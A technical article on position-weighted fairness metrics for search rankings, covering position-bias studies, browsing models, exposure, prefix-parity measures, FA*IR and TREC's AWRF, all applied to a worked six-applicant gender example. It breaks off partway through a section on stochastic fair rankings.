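# Position-Weighted Fairness Metrics for Search Rankings and the Evidence on Gender Bias

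## How position in a ranking determines who is seen

A search engine answers a query with a ranking, an ordered list of documents, images or people. Users look mostly at the top of the list, so position strongly affects which article people read or which job applicant an employer calls. Position-weighted fairness metrics measure how a ranking divides this attention. An analyst assigns each rank a weight for the attention it receives, adds up the weights for each group, such as women and men, or for each individual result, and compares the totals with a standard of fairness. Researchers disagree about which standard to use and make different assumptions about how people read a list.

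A ranking system gathers candidates, computes a score for each and sorts them from highest to lowest. *Fairness in Ranking* (Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich, 2022) gives an example from university admissions, in which each of eight applicants has a score that adds a school grade to two test marks, and the admissions officer interviews the top four in score order. In a search engine, the candidates are results that might answer the query, and the score estimates relevance, meaning how well a result meets the need behind the query. Some systems compute the score with a fixed formula that counts matching words, and others use a model trained on human judgments or past clicks. Analysts usually examine the list only down to a cutoff, written as k, such as the top 10.

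Sorting by relevance is the default because of the probability ranking principle, an argument from the 1970s. Suppose a list's value to the searcher is the sum, over all results, of each result's relevance times the attention its rank receives. Swapping a less relevant result with a more relevant one below it moves attention to the better result and raises the sum, so the sum is highest when results are in order of relevance. This holds whenever attention falls with rank, which is why the principle has lasted. But the sum counts only the searcher's benefit. In *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, Singh and Joachims (2018) question whether that is enough when the list contains people, products and opinions instead of library books.

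### Position bias and its measurement

Position bias is the tendency of users to look at and choose results near the top, whatever their quality. The effect of position is hard to separate from that of quality because the first result on Google is usually a good one. Many clicks on it could mean that people follow the order blindly or that they choose well. Experimenters distinguish between these explanations by changing the order of the results.

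*Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) used an eye tracker to record where Cornell University students looked as they answered ten questions using Google. In a second phase, some students saw Google's normal order, some saw the top two results swapped, and some saw all the results in reverse order. None of them noticed the changes. With the normal order, students looked at the first two results almost equally often but clicked on the first far more. Attention fell further after about the sixth result, where students had to scroll to see more, and rank made less difference beyond that point.

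The gap between looking and clicking at the top could still reflect quality, so judges rated the summaries that students saw on the page. When the first summary was the better of the top two, it took 19 of the 20 clicks that went to just one of them. When the second was better, it took only 2 of 7. On the pages with the exchanged results, a better summary in second place took 7 of 17. These counts are small and come from 16 students with usable recordings, but in both cases the better summary got less than half the clicks when it was in second place. Joachims and colleagues call the effect trust bias, meaning that people take a high rank as evidence of quality and click against their own reading of the summaries. *In Google we trust*, by Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, an overlapping team, reports the same conclusion about college students.

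A German replication in 2016 complicates this. Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, repeated the three conditions with 25 students. Google's top result drew up to 80% of first clicks in its usual place, about 55% when the experimenters moved it to second place, and about 50% at the bottom of the page. Position mattered, but many students still found the good result when it was lower down. In the statistical analysis, relevance influenced clicks more than position did, while position had more influence on what students looked at. Most participants studied library and information management or a related field, so they may well have been better searchers than the general public. What people look at is arguably more important for fairness than what they click, since nobody chooses a result they have not seen. Low placement also affects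 the searcher. Guan and Cutrell (2007), in *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, found that people searched longer and succeeded less often when the result they needed was low on the first page.

Eye tracking is too expensive to run on thousands of users, so the larger measurements rely on clicks. The usual starting point is a simple model in which a user clicks on a result only after examining it and finding it relevant:

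P(click on result d at rank r) = P(user examines rank r) × relevance of d

Click logs record clicks but not whether users looked at a result, so a result without clicks might be irrelevant or might not have been seen. Swapping results between ranks separates the effect of position from that of relevance. If the system shows the same result sometimes at rank 1 and sometimes at rank 5, its relevance is the same in both places, so the ratio of its two click rates equals the ratio of the probabilities that users examine those ranks.

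The live test in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) used a search engine for scientific articles. For seven days, the engine swapped its top result with one at a random rank between 1 and 21. The estimated chance that a user examined a result, relative to rank 1, fell roughly steadily with rank to a low of about 0.12. That figure partly reflects relevance as well as position, because the experimenters smoothed their noisy estimates with overall click rates, which depend on both.

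Swaps make the results worse for the people who receive them. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that avoids this by using existing logs. Companies often run several ranking systems side by side and assign users to them at random. If one system places a document at rank 2 and another places it at rank 5, the random assignment has the same effect as a swap, and the analyst only has to collect such cases from the logs. The team tested the method on the full-text search of arXiv, a server for scientific preprints, with about 53,000 queries, half of which went to a conventional swap experiment for comparison. The two attention curves had a similar shape, and the new one had narrower error margins. On Google Drive's search, with 877,689 queries, the method's results again came close to those of a swap experiment.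 Raw click rates were the furthest off of the methods compared because they don't account for relevance, so an analyst can't use them alone to measure position bias.

The simple click model leaves out trust bias, differences between queries and visual prominence, so any set of weights that depends on rank alone is an approximation. *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback* (2022) accounts for trust bias by modelling the chance of a click at rank r as α(r) × relevance + β(r), where β(r) covers clicks that a result gets because of its rank even when the user does not prefer it. *Revisiting the Examination Hypothesis with Query Specific Position Bias* (2010) lets the position-bias curve differ between queries. This seems sensible, since someone looking for a particular homepage has little reason to read on after finding it. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete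 Exposure Estimation* (2022) cites evidence that a result which stands out visually draws more attention than its position predicts.

### Four browsing models

A position weight is the number a measure assigns to a rank to represent how much attention that rank receives. Few analysts have attention measurements from the system they want to study, so most take their weights from a browsing model, which is an assumption about how users move down a list. *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* (Raj and Ekstrand, 2020) collects the four browsing models that fairness measures mainly use. Below, w(r) is the weight of rank r.

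The logarithmic model has the gentlest slope at depth:

w(r) = 1 / log₂(1 + r)

Rank 1 has weight 1, rank 3 has 0.5 and rank 7 has a third. The formula comes from discounted cumulative gain, a standard measure of search quality that multiplies each result's relevance by this weight and adds up the products. It is a convention and is not based on an explicit model of when readers stop reading. The logarithm can have any base, because changing the base multiplies every weight by the same constant and leaves each group's share unchanged. Raj and Ekstrand list a variant, 1 / log₂ max(r, 2), which does change the shares because it gives ranks 1 and 2 equal weight. The Cornell students looked at the first two results about equally, though they did not divide their clicks that way.

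The geometric model does have a story. After each result the reader stops with a fixed probability γ, and otherwise goes on to the next:

w(r) = γ × (1 − γ)^(r − 1)

The weight of rank r is the probability that the reader stops exactly there. The weights add up to 1 over an endless list, and the reader sees 1/γ results on average. With γ = 0.5, each rank receives half the attention of the one above, and the reader sees two results on average.

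Rank-biased precision, another measure of search quality, describes the same reader from the other side, by the probability p of continuing:

w(r) = p^r

If p = 1 − γ, these weights differ from the geometric ones only by a constant factor, so a group's share of attention is the same under both. The constant factor still affects measures that compare amounts of exposure instead of shares.

In the cascade model, the reader's decision to stop depends on what the list contains. Write s(i) for the probability that the result at rank i satisfies the reader, who then leaves, and p for the patience to go on after a result that does not:

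w(r) = p^(r − 1) × [1 − s(1)] × [1 − s(2)] × … × [1 − s(r − 1)]

In the cascade model, a good result at the top takes attention away from everything below it, and a poor one sends readers further down. The eye-tracking studies offer some support for this. When Joachims and colleagues reversed the order of Google's results, students read more summaries and the average rank of a clicked result went from 2.66 to 4.03. In the German replication, students spent 37.6 seconds on the reversed page and 16.5 on the normal one. The other three models cannot reproduce this change because their weights are the same whatever the list contains. However, the cascade model requires a relevance estimate for every result to calculate how much attention each one received.

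### Exposure, and an example with six applicants

Exposure is the attention that a result can expect to receive. For a fixed list it is just the weight of the result's rank. Some systems use stochastic ranking, which means that they draw the order at random from a distribution, so that the same query can give different lists. Exposure is then an average over the possible ranks:

Exposure(d) = Σ over r of P(d appears at rank r) × w(r)

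A group's exposure is the sum of its members' exposures. Singh and Joachims divide this sum by the number of members, which matters when groups differ in size. If a list with logarithmic weights has one woman at the top and five men below her, the woman has only 30% of the total exposure, even though her exposure is 1.00 and the average man's is 0.46.

Singh and Joachims explain exposure with an example in which the groups are of equal size, which avoids the difficulty. A website shows employers six applicants for a software engineering job. The men have relevance 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the women 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75 (later in the paper every value is 0.01 higher). Relevance here is a probability, so 0.77 means that 77% of the employers who send this query would find that applicant suitable. Sorting by relevance puts all three men above all three women.

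| Rank | Applicant | Relevance | Weight 1 / log₂(1 + rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Man | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 3 | Man | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Woman | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| 5 | Woman | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 6 | Woman | 0.75 | 0.36 |

Average exposure is 0.71 for the men and 0.39 for the women, and the women receive 35.5% of the total. The groups' average relevance differs by 0.03, or about 4%, but the average man receives 1.8 times as much exposure as the average woman. Singh and Joachims describe the women as getting 30% less exposure. Their formula gives a shortfall of 45%; the 30% figure is close to the 29-percentage-point gap between the two groups' shares of exposure.

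Sorting keeps only the order of the scores, so the size of the jump has little to do with the scores themselves. If the women's relevance scores had been 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the list and every exposure figure would have been the same.

### Groups, individuals and the searcher

Comparing the men's 0.71 with the women's 0.39 tests group fairness, a requirement on how a ranking treats each group as a whole. Analysts running such a test usually name a protected group, the one whose possible disadvantage they want to measure, which here is the women. Individual fairness ignores groups. Pitoura, Stefanidis and Koutrika (2021), in *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations*, trace it to the idea that a system should treat similar entities similarly. In a ranking, this means that results of similar relevance should receive similar exposure.

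The ranking of the six applicants fails the individual test even among the men. The man at rank 1 gets twice the exposure of the man at rank 3, though their relevance differs by only 0.02. Comparing women with men would not reveal this gap. Suppose the system tosses a coin before each search to decide whether the three men or the three women go on top, keeping the usual order within each group. Both groups then have the same average expected exposure, 0.55, but the first man still has an expected exposure of 0.72 and the third man 0.43.

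When attention falls with rank, no single list can strictly satisfy the individual fairness requirement, because two equally relevant applicants cannot both be ranked first. *Equity of Attention* (2018) therefore sums attention over many rankings and requires each person's total to be proportional to their total relevance.

Nearly all the metrics discussed here measure fairness to the people on the list. Pitoura and colleagues call these people producers and distinguish them from consumers, the people who search. A job site could divide exposure evenly among applicants and still serve small employers worse than large ones, which would be unfair to searchers. Fairness to producers also affects searchers, because moving anyone up the list for fairness departs from the order that serves the searcher best.

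How much the searcher loses from a reordering depends on the gap in relevance between the groups. Among the six applicants, placing all three women above all three men raises the women's share of exposure from 35.5% to 64.5% and lowers the list's value to employers by only 1.1%, measured by the sum underlying the probability ranking principle. If the women's relevance were close to zero, the same change would greatly reduce that value. Singh and Joachims see this trade-off between the searcher's benefit and the rights of those on the list as inherent, and expect different applications to settle it differently.

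### The same list under other browsing models

The women's 35.5% depends on both the order of the applicants and one assumption about the list's readers. Here is the same order under other assumptions, with weights scaled so that rank 1 has weight 1.

| Assumed reader | Weights at ranks 1 to 6 | Women's share |
|---|---|---|
| Continues with probability 0.9 | 1.00, 0.90, 0.81, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59 | 42.2% |
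| Logarithmic, 1 / log₂(1 + r) | 1.00, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43, 0.39, 0.36 | 35.5% |
| Logarithmic, ranks 1 and 2 equal | 1.00, 1.00, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43, 0.39 | 33.4% |
| Cascade, stops with half the probability of relevance | 1.00, 0.60, 0.36, 0.22, 0.14, 0.08 | 18.4% |
| Continues with probability 0.5 | 1.00, 0.50, 0.25, 0.13, 0.06, 0.03 | 11.1% |
| Cascade, stops at the first suitable applicant | 1.00, 0.20, 0.04, 0.01, 0.002, 0.001 | 0.9% |

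The rows with a fixed continuation probability apply to both the geometric model and rank-biased precision. Under both, women's share for this list is p³ / (1 + p³), because each woman is three places below a man. The two cascade rows assume that an employer has full patience (p = 1) and that the employer's opinions of the applicants are independent.

The bottom row describes a realistic case. An employer who wants one suitable person and reads down until one turns up will stop at the first man four times out of five. An employer choosing ten people to interview behaves more like the reader in the top row, and for that employer the same ranking is only mildly unequal. Two analysts can therefore agree on the list, the applicants and the definition of exposure, but if they assume different reading behavior, one may report that the women get two fifths of the attention and the other that they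 get a hundredth.

Measured curves narrow the range somewhat. On the scientific search engine, the chance that a reader examined a result fell no lower than about 0.12 within the first 21 ranks. At rank 21, the logarithmic formula gives 0.22, and a model in which the reader continues with probability 0.9 gives 0.12. Weights that halve at each rank give less than one millionth, which is far too steep for people looking through scientific papers but may be about right for someone who wants a particular homepage and finds it at once. We can infer little about employers from either group, and there is evidence that recruiters read lists differently from web searchers.

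## The view that each group should have its share of the visible places

One standard of fairness, which researchers call statistical parity or demographic parity, requires only that each group hold its share of the places people see. Its supporters deliberately leave out relevance, so if half the applicants for a job are women, about half the names near the top of the list should be women's, whatever the applicants' scores.

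Supporters of this view hold it mainly because relevance scores may reflect past discrimination. *FA\*IR* (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of airline pilots. If Black pilots have had fewer chances to fly, they have fewer flight hours, and an employer who ranks pilots by hours repeats the earlier unfairness even though every hour counts the same. In *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs*, Yang and Stoyanovich (2016) also want measures that help engineers correct for historical discrimination in the data behind a ranking. A standard that compares exposure with relevance would not detect the unfairness to the pilots, because it assumes the scores are fair.

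The other reason is practical. An outsider can rarely see a commercial engine's scores or find out who was qualified, but anyone with an account can run a query and count the results from each group. Sapiezynski, Zeng and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation*, designed their measure for outside auditors. Auditors still need to know each person's group, and often have to guess it from names or photographs. When Sapiezynski and colleagues ran face-recognition software on dating profiles, the gender it assigned differed from the one people had stated in 8% to 13% of cases, depending on race. *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness* (2025) develops ways to estimate such measures when group labels are missing.

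### Shares in successive prefixes

A prefix is the part of a list from the top down to some rank. Yang and Stoyanovich reason that a higher place is worth more, so parity matters more near the top. They stop at ranks 10, 20, 30 and so on, compare the protected group's share of each prefix with its share of the whole list, and give later stops less weight. Their first measure is the normalized discounted difference, rND. With women as the protected group and N people on the list:

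rND = (1/Z) × Σ over i = 10, 20, 30, … of |women in top i / i − women in list / N| / log₂ i

Z is the largest value the sum could take for any order of the same people. A score of 0 means parity at every stop, and 1 means the worst possible order.

The second measure, rKL, replaces the simple difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two distributions:

D(P‖Q) = Σ over groups g of P(g) × log [P(g) / Q(g)]

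Here P(g) is the group's share of the prefix and Q(g) is its share of the whole list. The divergence handles any number of groups. It also changes smoothly near zero, where rND has a kink, so rKL is easier to use when training a ranker. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) uses rKL as one of its fairness measures.

The third measure, rRD, compares the ratio of women to men in each prefix with the ratio in the whole list. Ratios are unstable when the denominator is small, and Yang and Stoyanovich set any fraction containing a zero to 0. They conclude that rRD makes sense only when the protected group is at most half of the population and the ranking does not favour it.

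The measures can give quite different values for the same data. Yang and Stoyanovich ranked nearly 7,000 criminal defendants from a well-known dataset by number of prior arrests, with Black defendants as the protected group. They found an rND of 0.23 and an rKL of 0.04.

The list of six applicants from the previous section, three men followed by three women, is too short to have a rank 10. *Evaluating Fairness in Argument Retrieval* (2021) uses a version of the metric that checks every rank i and divides by log₂(i + 1), so it works for this list.

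| Prefix | Women's share | Gap from 50% | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Top 2 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Top 3 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 4 | 25% | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Top 5 | 40% | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Top 6 | 50% | 0.00 | 0.36 |

The gaps multiplied by the discounts add up to 1.21. No order of three men and three women gives a higher total, so rND is 1, and rKL is also 1. Putting all the women first would give the same scores, because both measures treat the groups symmetrically. The list's rRD is 0.80, because the women-first order gives a larger sum of ratio gaps.

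No ranking of these applicants can get a perfect score, because the first prefix contains only one person and so is all male or all female. Even an order that alternates men and women has an rND of 0.51. Measuring only at every tenth rank, as rND originally did, avoids this problem but ignores the order within each block of ten.

### Testing for bad luck

Even an unbiased process would produce some uneven prefixes by chance. FA\*IR, the method of Zehlike and colleagues, allows for this by treating a fair ranking as a series of coin tosses in which each place goes to the protected group with probability p, the target share. For every prefix, the analyst calculates the probability that these tosses would produce as few protected candidates as the prefix contains, or fewer. The list fails if that probability is at or below a chosen level for any prefix.

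For p = 0.5 and a 10% significance level, a list needs no women in its top 3, but it needs at least one by rank 4, two by rank 7 and three by rank 9. For the six applicants, the probabilities at ranks 1 to 6 are 0.50, 0.25, 0.125, 0.31, 0.50 and 0.66. The lowest comes from the all-male top 3 and equals the chance of tossing three tails in a row. It is above 0.10, so this order passes even though it had the worst possible rND.

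Zehlike and colleagues illustrate the test with searches on XING, a job platform used mostly in German-speaking countries. The top 10 results for "economist" and for "copywriter" each had nine men and one woman, but the woman ranked first among the economists and seventh among the copywriters. With a target of 40%, a list needs one woman by rank 5 and two by rank 9, so the copywriter list fails at rank 5 and the economist list at rank 9. At rank 10, rND would give both lists the same score. Under logarithmic weights, the woman gets 22% of the top 10's exposure in the economist list and 7% in the copywriter list.

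Testing every prefix raises the number of false alarms. With a target of one half and a 10% significance level for each test, a list made by fair coin tosses fails somewhere in its first 12 ranks about 15% of the time. Zehlike and colleagues calculate a stricter level for the individual tests that keeps the overall rate at 10%. For a list of 1,000 people and the same target, that level is just under 1%.

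FA\*IR can also repair a list. The algorithm puts protected candidates in one queue and the others in a second, each sorted from best to worst, and fills the ranks from the top. When the minimum count for a prefix requires a protected candidate, the algorithm takes the best one left. Otherwise it takes the better of the two candidates at the front of the queues. The order within each group stays the same, and candidates move only as far as the test requires.

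The coin-toss model assumes a pool so large that choosing one person does not affect who remains. With six applicants this is wrong, because after one man takes first place, three of the remaining five are women. *hyperFA\*IR* (Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) replaces the coin tosses with draws from the actual pool, without putting anyone back, and so uses the hypergeometric distribution instead of the binomial. Only one of the 20 ways to choose three people from these six gives three men, so an all-male top 3 has a probability of 1/20, or 0.05, and the list now fails at the 10% level.

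The list of six applicants still fails after the correction for multiple tests. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues take the smallest prefix probability in the list and compute a fairness score, which is how often a random order of the same pool would have one at least as small. The score here is again 0.05, because no other order is as extreme. Swapping the third man and the first woman, whose relevance differs by 0.01, is enough to make the list pass. The swap raises the women's share of exposure only from 35.5% to 37.6%, so a list that passes the test can be almost as unequal in exposure as one that fails.

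The correction matters most when the list covers much of the pool. The hypergeometric and binomial models begin to diverge once the list covers more than about a tenth of it. In one university's ranking of students by grades, women were over-represented except at the very top, and the bottom 30% of the list was entirely male. The hypergeometric model flagged this, with a fairness score of 1.68%, but the binomial model did not. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues consider the lower part of the list important too, because waiting lists and fallback offers depend on it. Their method can also build in a quota by giving protected candidates more weight in the draw. If 30% of the pool is protected and the expected share is to start at 50%, each protected candidate gets 2.33 times the weight of any other candidate. The expected share then drifts back toward the pool's share as candidates are drawn.

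### Skew and NDKL

Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, wanted a number that is easy to explain for LinkedIn's recruiter search. Skew@k looks at a single prefix and takes the natural logarithm of a ratio:

Skew@k for group g = ln [share of g in the top k / target share of g]

A skew of zero means the group has exactly its target share, and a negative skew means it has less. Because skew is a logarithm, half the target share and twice the target share are equally far from zero, at −0.69 and +0.69. (A worked example in the paper gives ln 0.5 as −0.3, which is the base-10 logarithm.) MinSkew@k is the lowest skew of any group, so it measures how badly the worst-off group fares.

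For the women among the six applicants, Skew@3 is the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity. Skew@4 is −0.69, Skew@5 is −0.22 and Skew@6 is 0. An analyst can therefore change the score from infinitely bad to perfectly fair by moving the cutoff from 3 to 6. Geyik and colleagues acknowledge that the measure depends on k and needs some adjustment to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.

Geyik and colleagues avoid choosing a cutoff by using NDKL, which averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence over all prefixes, weighting the prefix of length i by 1 / log₂(i + 1). Despite the similar name, NDKL is scaled differently from rKL. rKL divides by the worst total possible for the same people, while NDKL divides by the sum of the weights. The ranking of the six applicants has an rKL of 1 but an NDKL of 0.47, and an all-male list would have an NDKL of 0.69. NDKL doesn't show which group is losing,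 so they recommend skew for that.

They build lists using a rule that makes no allowance for chance. For every k, the top k places must include at least p × k (rounded down) members of a group with target share p. With p = 0.5, the first woman must appear by rank 2, two places earlier than under FA\*IR. The six-applicant list breaks the rule at ranks 2, 3 and 4.

### Weighting the shares by attention

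Prefix measures account for position bias only indirectly, through the discount at each cutoff. Sapiezynski and colleagues instead use an explicit browsing model to add up each group's exposure, then compare the groups' shares with the target distribution. Raj and Ekstrand later named this measure attention-weighted rank fairness, or AWRF.

The choice of weights is central to the original paper. Sapiezynski and colleagues object to the logarithmic model because its weights fall so slowly that the last eight results in a list of 100 together get more attention than the first. They mostly use geometric weights. Since how steeply attention really falls is usually unknown, they instead test whether the list would be fair for at least one plausible reader. The list fails if there is no such reader; otherwise, the auditor checks whether real users behave that way.

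The same list can look biased against a group under one set of weights and in its favour under another. Sapiezynski and colleagues collected 672 lists of 100 profiles from a dating site. White profiles held first place more often than expected from their share of the lists, while Black profiles were over-represented in the other high places. With steep weights, more of the lists were unfair to Black users than to others, but the reverse was true with gentler weights, under which people see 30% to 45% of the results.

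For the six applicants, Sapiezynski and colleagues' threshold allows the women's share of exposure to fall to about 30%. The women get at least that share when readers continue to the next result with a probability of at least 0.75. By this test, the list is therefore fair only if the employer reads most of it.

### The TREC Fair Ranking Track

AWRF became widely known through TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, where research teams run their search systems on shared data. TREC's fair ranking track began with academic search. *Overview of the TREC 2019 Fair Ranking Track* (Biega, Diaz and colleagues, 2020) describes a task in which teams reordered paper abstracts without knowing which groups of authors the organisers would compare.

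The 2021 and 2022 tracks moved to Wikipedia, where volunteers organise projects around topics and search for articles to improve. An article low in the results is less likely to get their attention. Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues (2023), in *Overview of the TREC 2021 Fair Ranking Track*, report that teams knew they had to be fair to geographic regions but did not know that the second attribute was the gender of people in biographies. Teams had to produce a single list of 1,000 articles per query for one task and 100 shorter lists per query for the other, which used a different measure that compares exposure with relevance.

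The single-list score has two factors:

AWRF = 1 − JS(exposure shares, target shares)

Score = AWRF × nDCG

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average. It lies between 0 and 1 when computed with base-2 logarithms. nDCG is discounted cumulative gain divided by its highest possible value. The metric multiplies the fairness term by nDCG, so a system scores well only if its results are both relevant and fair.

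The two groups among the six applicants receive 35.5% and 64.5% of the exposure, against a target of 50% each. The divergence is 0.016 and AWRF is 0.98. The track's own weights, which are equal for ranks 1 and 2, also give 0.98.

### Why the measures disagree about six people

An alternating list that starts with a man gives a useful comparison.

| Measure | Fair result | Men first | Alternating |
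|---|---|---|---|
| rND, every rank | 0 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| rRD, every rank | 0 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| rKL, every rank | 0 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| FA\*IR, lowest prefix probability | above 0.10 | 0.125 (pass) | 0.50 (pass) |
| hyperFA\*IR, fairness score | at least 0.10 | 0.05 (fail) | 0.75 (pass) |
| Skew@3 for women | 0 | −∞ | −0.41 |
| NDKL | 0 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| AWRF, logarithmic weights | 1 | 0.98 | 0.996 |

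Much of the disagreement between rND and AWRF comes from their scales. The worst order of these particular people sets the worst rND value, so a list can easily reach it. AWRF has no such adjustment, and with a target of one half, even a list with no women scores 0.69, so the usable scale runs from 0.69 to 1. The divergence also grows slowly at first, roughly with the square of the gap, which is why a shortfall of 14.5 percentage points lowers the score so little. Taking the square root of the divergence, a common way to turn it into a distance, would lower the score to 0.88. An AWRF of 0.98 is therefore weak evidence that a list is fair, and it is better to report the exposure shares beside it.

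Unlike the other measures, the tests depend on the amount of evidence. Suppose a list ranked 30 men above 30 women. Under the coin-toss model, the chance of an all-male top 30 is about one in a billion, so the list clearly fails FA\*IR. Its AWRF is 0.99, slightly better than for the six applicants, because logarithmic weights are flatter further down the list. A list of six people may pass the tests only because it is too short to show anything.

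### Choosing the target

Every measure described so far needs a target distribution, and the choice of target can matter more than the formula. Yang and Stoyanovich use the composition of the list itself. This needs no outside data, but an auditor who relies on it cannot detect that a search engine left women out before ranking began. Sapiezynski and colleagues often use the same target and warn that an auditor should first check how the company collected and filtered its candidates. National statistics can help for a broad query such as "nurse", but they are little use for a narrow one, such as a search for Android developers with three years' experience in one Alabama town.

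Geyik and colleagues distinguish between targets based on all candidates, which give demographic parity, and targets based only on candidates who meet the search criteria. LinkedIn chose the second kind, which comes close to equal opportunity, meaning that qualified people have the same chance of appearing near the top whatever their group. That choice brings back some of the judgment that supporters of parity distrust, because criteria such as years of experience can reflect past discrimination, just as scores can.

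Zehlike and colleagues let laws or voluntary commitments set the target share. They cite a US goal for people with disabilities to make up 12% of federal agency workers, and a Spanish rule requiring at least 40% of candidates in larger voting districts to be women.

The TREC organisers averaged each group's share among relevant articles with an outside reference, using world population for regions and equality for gender. Copying Wikipedia's existing mix would have rewarded systems for reproducing its biases, while demanding equal exposure would have ignored real differences in which articles are relevant to a topic. Nobody has data on what the mix would be without bias. Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues (2023) kept this compromise in *Overview of the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track*.

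The organisers' data include 353,301 biographies labelled female and 1,495,445 labelled male, so women account for 19% of these biographies. For a topic with that mix, and leaving other genders aside, the averaged target would be about 35%, halfway between women's existing share and equality. A ranking that gave women 35.5% of exposure would almost exactly meet that target, although it would heavily favour women relative to their share of existing articles and fall well short of equality. The halfway point is a reasonable convention, but the organisers had no evidence that it is the right one.

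### The objection that relevance is missing

Critics object that a list can satisfy all these measures and still be useless. In the 2021 TREC results, for example, two runs returned almost nothing relevant, with an nDCG of 0.0035. Their AWRF was still about 0.62, close to the 0.64 of a run from the same team with an nDCG of 0.21. Raj and Ekstrand warn that using parity measures alone to evaluate or tune a system may make its rankings worse.

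Supporters reply that nobody has to use these metrics alone. FA\*IR picks the best candidates that its minimum counts allow, and TREC multiplies fairness by nDCG. But multiplying the two scores does not settle how much each should count. In 2021 the AWRF scores varied widely among the better systems and largely determined their order. In 2022 the organisers crossed gender with location, occupation and other attributes to make more than 11 million combined groups. AWRF then ranged only from 0.44 to 0.52, and the run with the highest nDCG won, although seven others had a higher AWRF.

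Raj and Ekstrand add that parity measures suit rankings already optimised for relevance, especially when many results are relevant or relevance data are missing. A gap between groups may then point to unfairness in the relevance data. This seems the strongest use of the measures, but they can't identify what caused a gap. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues note that a ranking by height would justifiably put more men at the top. Zehlike and colleagues expect the user of FA\*IR to know already that the grounds for a low ranking were inappropriate.

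Every figure in the table above would be the same if the women among the six applicants had relevance scores close to zero. Someone who thinks the relevance scores reflect discrimination will accept this, but someone who trusts them will want a measure that gives different results in the two cases.

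## The view that a group's exposure should match its relevance

A ranking exists to help someone find something, so many researchers think a group's exposure should depend on how relevant its members are to the searcher. In Raj and Ekstrand's formulation, a group that supplies 10% of the relevance for a query should receive about 10% of the exposure. Under this view, the share of women among job applicants matters only to the extent that those women suit the employers who are searching.

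Making exposure proportional to relevance differs from sorting by relevance, which can turn a tiny lead in relevance into a large lead in exposure. Zehlike and colleagues distinguish pre-existing bias, which affects the scores before ranking, from technical bias, which position adds afterwards. Parity addresses pre-existing bias, while proportional exposure addresses technical bias. Someone who wants proportional exposure accepts the relevance scores and objects only when the ranking magnifies their differences.

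Singh and Joachims also apply the idea to searches unrelated to hiring. Someone who searches for images of CEOs may treat the results as a sample of real CEOs, but sorting by relevance can fill the page with men even if users' relevance judgments match the true proportions. When the results are opinions, proportional exposure gives speakers access to the listeners who want to hear them.

### Two ratios for the six applicants

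Singh and Joachims define three constraints, of which a ranking system can adopt whichever suits its purpose. For women and men, with every quantity averaged over the members of the group, they are:

Demographic parity: exposure of women = exposure of men

Disparate treatment: exposure of women / relevance of women = exposure of men / relevance of men

Disparate impact: clicks on women / relevance of women = clicks on men / relevance of men

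In the simple click model, a result's expected clicks equal its exposure times its relevance. Dividing one side of the second equation by the other gives the disparate treatment ratio, and doing the same with the third gives the disparate impact ratio. A ratio of 1 is fair. The figures below are for the six applicants when the three men are ranked first, using logarithmic weights.

| Group average | Men | Women | Women / men |
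|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Exposure | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Expected clicks | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Exposure / relevance | 0.90 | 0.51 | **0.57** (treatment) |
| Clicks / relevance | 0.71 | 0.39 | **0.55** (impact) |

(Singh and Joachims divide men by women and so report a treatment ratio of 1.75.)

The relevance gap of 0.03 would justify only a very small difference in exposure. The women's average relevance is 96% of the men's, so proportional exposure would give them 49.0% of the total, but they get 35.5%. For that share to be proportional, their average relevance would have to be about 0.44 instead of 0.76.

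The impact ratio is less closely tied to merit than its definition suggests. A group's clicks divided by its relevance equals its average exposure, weighted toward its more relevant members. If all members are about equally relevant, this is close to the plain average, which is why the impact ratio here matches the exposure ratio of 0.55. If every woman's relevance had been 0.02, the impact constraint would still have required about as much exposure for the women as for the men. Only the treatment constraint would give a group with 10% of the relevance 10% of the exposure.

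The names of the two measures are also misleading. In US law, as Pitoura and colleagues explain, disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means that a rule that is the same for everyone still harms one group, as when an employer required a high school diploma for unskilled work and so excluded applicants of color. Raj and Ekstrand regard exposure as an impact of the system, so they call the measures the exposed utility ratio and the realized utility ratio.

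### Finding the most useful fair ranking

A single list can rarely satisfy any of these constraints exactly, so Singh and Joachims use stochastic rankings. They describe one by a table P, in which P(i, j) is the probability that applicant i appears at rank j. Every row adds up to 1 because each applicant must appear somewhere, and every column adds up to 1 because each rank holds one applicant. The expected value of the ranking to the searcher is:

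U = Σ over i and j of P(i, j) × relevance(i) × w(j)

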